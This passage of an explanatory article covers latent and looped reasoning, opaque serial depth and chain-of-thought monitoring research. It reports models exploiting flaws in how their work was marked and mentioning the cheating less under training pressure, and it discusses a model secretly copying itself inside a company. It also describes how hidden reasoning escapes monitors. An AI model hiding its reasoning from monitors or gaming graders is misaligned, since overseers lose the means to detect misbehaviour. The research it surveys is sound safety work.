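But hidden steps are harder to train. A worked solution gives the right token at every position, so a model can learn from all positions in parallel. Nobody can write down the right hidden vectors in advance, and the model has to compute each one before it can start on the next. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) lists training and interpretability as the main difficulties. One advantage of hidden steps in training is that the calculation that adjusts the weights can run back through the whole series, whereas choosing a token interrupts it.

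### Loops and tokens compared

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) represents a problem as a network of small operations, arranged in levels because some need the results of others. A chain of thought can work through the network with one token per operation. A looped or latent model can do all the operations on a level at once, so it needs only one round per level. For example, combining 64 rearrangements of five cups in pairs takes 63 merges but only six rounds.

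The latent model takes fewer rounds but must be larger. In these constructions, it needs enough parameters for the whole network, while the chain needs a model just big enough to compute one operation. The latent model is therefore a poor way to represent a compact procedure. It also saves no rounds if every operation depends on the one before, because the network then has as many levels as operations.

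Xu and Sato also prove a limit on short chains. TC^k is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve in depth (log n)^k, so TC0 is the case k = 0. Looped and latent models with (log n)^k rounds can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while a chain of thought with (log n)^k tokens can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). For a million-token input, (log n)² is about 400 tokens. A chain of that length splits into 20 blocks of 20 tokens, and a constant-depth circuit can replace each block, as it could the logarithmic chains discussed earlier. The whole chain is therefore no deeper than about 20 rounds of a loop.

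The separation holds only if the circuit classes differ, which nobody has proved. It also allows a different model for each input length, with vectors that grow polynomially in that length. The result for TC^k needs numbers with about log n bits. With a constant number of bits, the looped and latent models correspond only to circuits without majority gates.

Chain of thought has an advantage over latent reasoning on some approximate counting problems, such as estimating how many true/false assignments satisfy a logical formula. A model that samples its tokens can try random cases and count the successes. The latent models in the proof can't do this because they make no random choices between output tokens. The proof assumes that some of these problems have an efficient randomized method but no efficient deterministic one. The advantage comes more from randomness than from text, so a latent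 model given random numbers might do as well.

Xu and Sato trained small models on four tasks with fast parallel solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding whether a path exists | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100 |
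| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The looped models needed far fewer rounds than the chain-of-thought models needed tokens, but each round takes more work than a token because it reprocesses the whole input. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is comparable because a loop makes better use of parallel hardware. The looped models were less convenient to train, since they needed a graded series of problems for some tasks, while known algorithms supplied every step of the chains. Xu and Sato left Coconut out of the experiments because it was harder to train than the looped models.

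### Folding the chain into the loop

In October, Zhou and Lu (2026) showed in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* how to hide part of a chain without making the model bigger. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine with a fixed set of weights and constant precision. It runs its block L times per token, with each run carrying out one step of an intermediate machine, and writes down only the state after every L steps. For the six cup swaps in the first table of cup orders, a transformer using this method with L = 3 would write CEBDA and ACDBE and omit the other four orders.

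The number of tokens and the stretch of text the model must look back over both shrink by a factor of L, but the total serial work and the total stored hidden state stay the same. With L = 10, a computation of a million steps takes 100,000 tokens, but the block still runs a million times. The construction also limits L to a root of the amount of memory the simulated machine uses.

So a model can apply the same small rule in written tokens or internally, and the length of its chain of thought doesn't necessarily reflect how much serial work it did. The model could still be using a general procedure even if readers could no longer see that procedure in the text.

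Zhou and Lu make no claims about whether training would find such a model, and they assume that the input is already arranged correctly in the model's memory. They conjecture that a large L would make learning difficult, since next-token prediction gives no labels for the hidden steps. This fits the earlier learning-theory results, in which complete traces made the right rule much easier to find. A trace that shows every tenth state falls between a complete trace and a bare answer.

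### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term opaque serial depth for the longest serial computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. They measure it as the circuit depth between such steps. Each gate in this circuit either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number.

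Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

| Layer | Operations in order | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply the input by a weight (1), turn negative results into zero (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply four inputs by weights (1), add the products in pairs (2), turn negative results into zero (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply four inputs by weights (1), add the products in pairs (2) | 3 |
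| Total | | 9 |

Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one circuit that computes the function and report it as an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bounds are 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. Text length has little effect on these bounds. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only eight.

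Other architectures behave very differently. In the table, L is the number of layers and D is the number of values in each vector. The last column assumes 60 layers, 4,096 values per vector, 131,072 tokens and, for latent thought, 10,000 thoughts. It leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how the bounds scale.

| Architecture | Upper bound grows like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | L(log T + log D) | 1,740 |
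| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 1.6 million |
| Continuous latent thought | L × number of thoughts × (log T + log D) | 17 million |
| Hidden memory that the model can read and rewrite | no limit in these terms | |

The serial depth figure for recurrent models is too high for some popular designs. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out that Mamba and DeltaNet, two kinds of recurrent layer, usually run one token at a time but have an equivalent parallel form. Their updates can be merged, so their true serial depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's.

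Looping a transformer's layers multiplies its depth by the number of rounds. One variant increases the depth much further by letting rounds share the same stored vectors. The first round at a new position can then read the vectors stored by the last round at an earlier position, so the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. A standard transformer has no such path from later layers back to earlier ones.

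### DiffusionGemma

Whether a model counts as deep can depend on what counts as readable. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, whereas Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes the tokens it is considering.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated an upper bound of 608,016 if nobody can read these intermediate states. This is 28.6 times the 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the states are readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The larger bound is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

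To find out which figure is more realistic, the researchers limited each vector to tokens with a probability above 3 percent. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. More than 85 percent of the remaining tokens were either guesses at the final text at or near that position, or close in meaning to it. DiffusionGemma's output was also about as informative to monitors as Gemma 4's.

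Even so, the finished text can leave out a step that the model needed. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor would miss the 3 if it had only the final text and not the revisions. Engels and colleagues warn that their findings depend on details of the model's design and training, and that later models could be much more opaque.

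Sheffield and colleagues reach a stricter verdict because they define in advance what counts as readable. They count a step only if it produces tokens whose meanings come from pretraining on human-understandable material. This excludes continuous vectors, invented symbols and mixtures of tokens, so they class DiffusionGemma as deep. They doubt that tools for interpreting hidden states can fully replace readable text, and expect such tools to work less well on bigger models. The advantage of their rule is that a company can apply it before training, from the design alone, but ordinary training never changes the result, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible.

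### Why depth doesn't measure ability

The November definition also uses more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Because several operations then fit into one gate, the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model falls from 4,490 to 1,954. The model is the same, so neither number measures how well it reasons.

If a function has no circuit of reasonable size shallower than 5,000, a model whose depth has an upper bound of 4,490 can't compute it in one pass. But a high bound doesn't show that a model uses the depth for anything useful. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, each of the 61 layers performs two long normalization routines that each add about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. These routines work on only 16 numbers at a time and contain nothing learned. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting score a flaw in their definition.

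A larger model can also have a lower bound on its depth. The calculator that Engels and colleagues used gives a bound of 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter version. The small transformers showed that a model with plenty of layers for merging six rearrangements may still fail to learn how.

Models can also get better at hidden reasoning without getting deeper. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, reason better without a chain of thought. Some architecture changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and reasoning without a chain are strongly correlated. The depth of open models has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues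 estimate that it would rise by about 22 percent a year if past trends in computing power and model design continued, doubling in three to four years. Because hidden reasoning can improve while depth stays low and stable, companies need to test directly what a model can do without a chain, even though the result depends on how hard the testers try to bring the ability out.

### Reading the procedure

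If a model works through a procedure in text, people and other models can read it. Sheffield and colleagues argue that this matters most for harmful plans that take many dependent steps, such as setting up a hidden copy of the model inside a company. A model that can do little serial work internally has to put some of that planning in its chain of thought. The argument does not cover bad behaviour that takes little planning. The experiments on written traces also showed that a chain can hold a model's working state without being a complete or faithful account of it.

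In practice, monitoring the chain of thought has worked fairly well. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read it do better than those that see only a model's actions, and longer chains are usually easier to monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in the method alongside others, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

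Architecture is one threat to keeping the serial work in readable tokens. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The reported technique was "recurrent depth", another name for looping. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) also reports him saying that the company is committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable.

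A factor of two is tiny compared with what full latent reasoning would allow, but it isn't negligible. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The cause is unclear, though looping and better pretraining could each have contributed.

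Training can do similar damage without a change of architecture. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon in which a small training run put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts. The model sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in how its work was marked. The share of cases in which it cheated without mentioning it rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by about a quarter, while words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent. In a comparable run where the thoughts were hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the pressure on the thoughts probably made the model mention its cheating less.

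OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Because of this and the gains in hidden reasoning, the company expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are already weakening in its tests.

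Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. It needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. The extra stage helped in all three models whose chains the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, whether by compressing them, training against a monitor or training on synthetic documents. But better training can't force a model to write out work that its architecture lets it do outside the chain of thought.

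Reading the chain would matter less if developers could rely on a model's values in situations that its training never covered. Soares, as described earlier, predicts that they can't. Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), found that some values do carry over. After they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour fell almost to zero in a test where they had to act in fictional dilemmas rather than give advice. Training on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey, writing for a team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and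 that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on reasons may generalize better than training on examples of good conduct, but results on older models are weak evidence about what a much more capable one would do.
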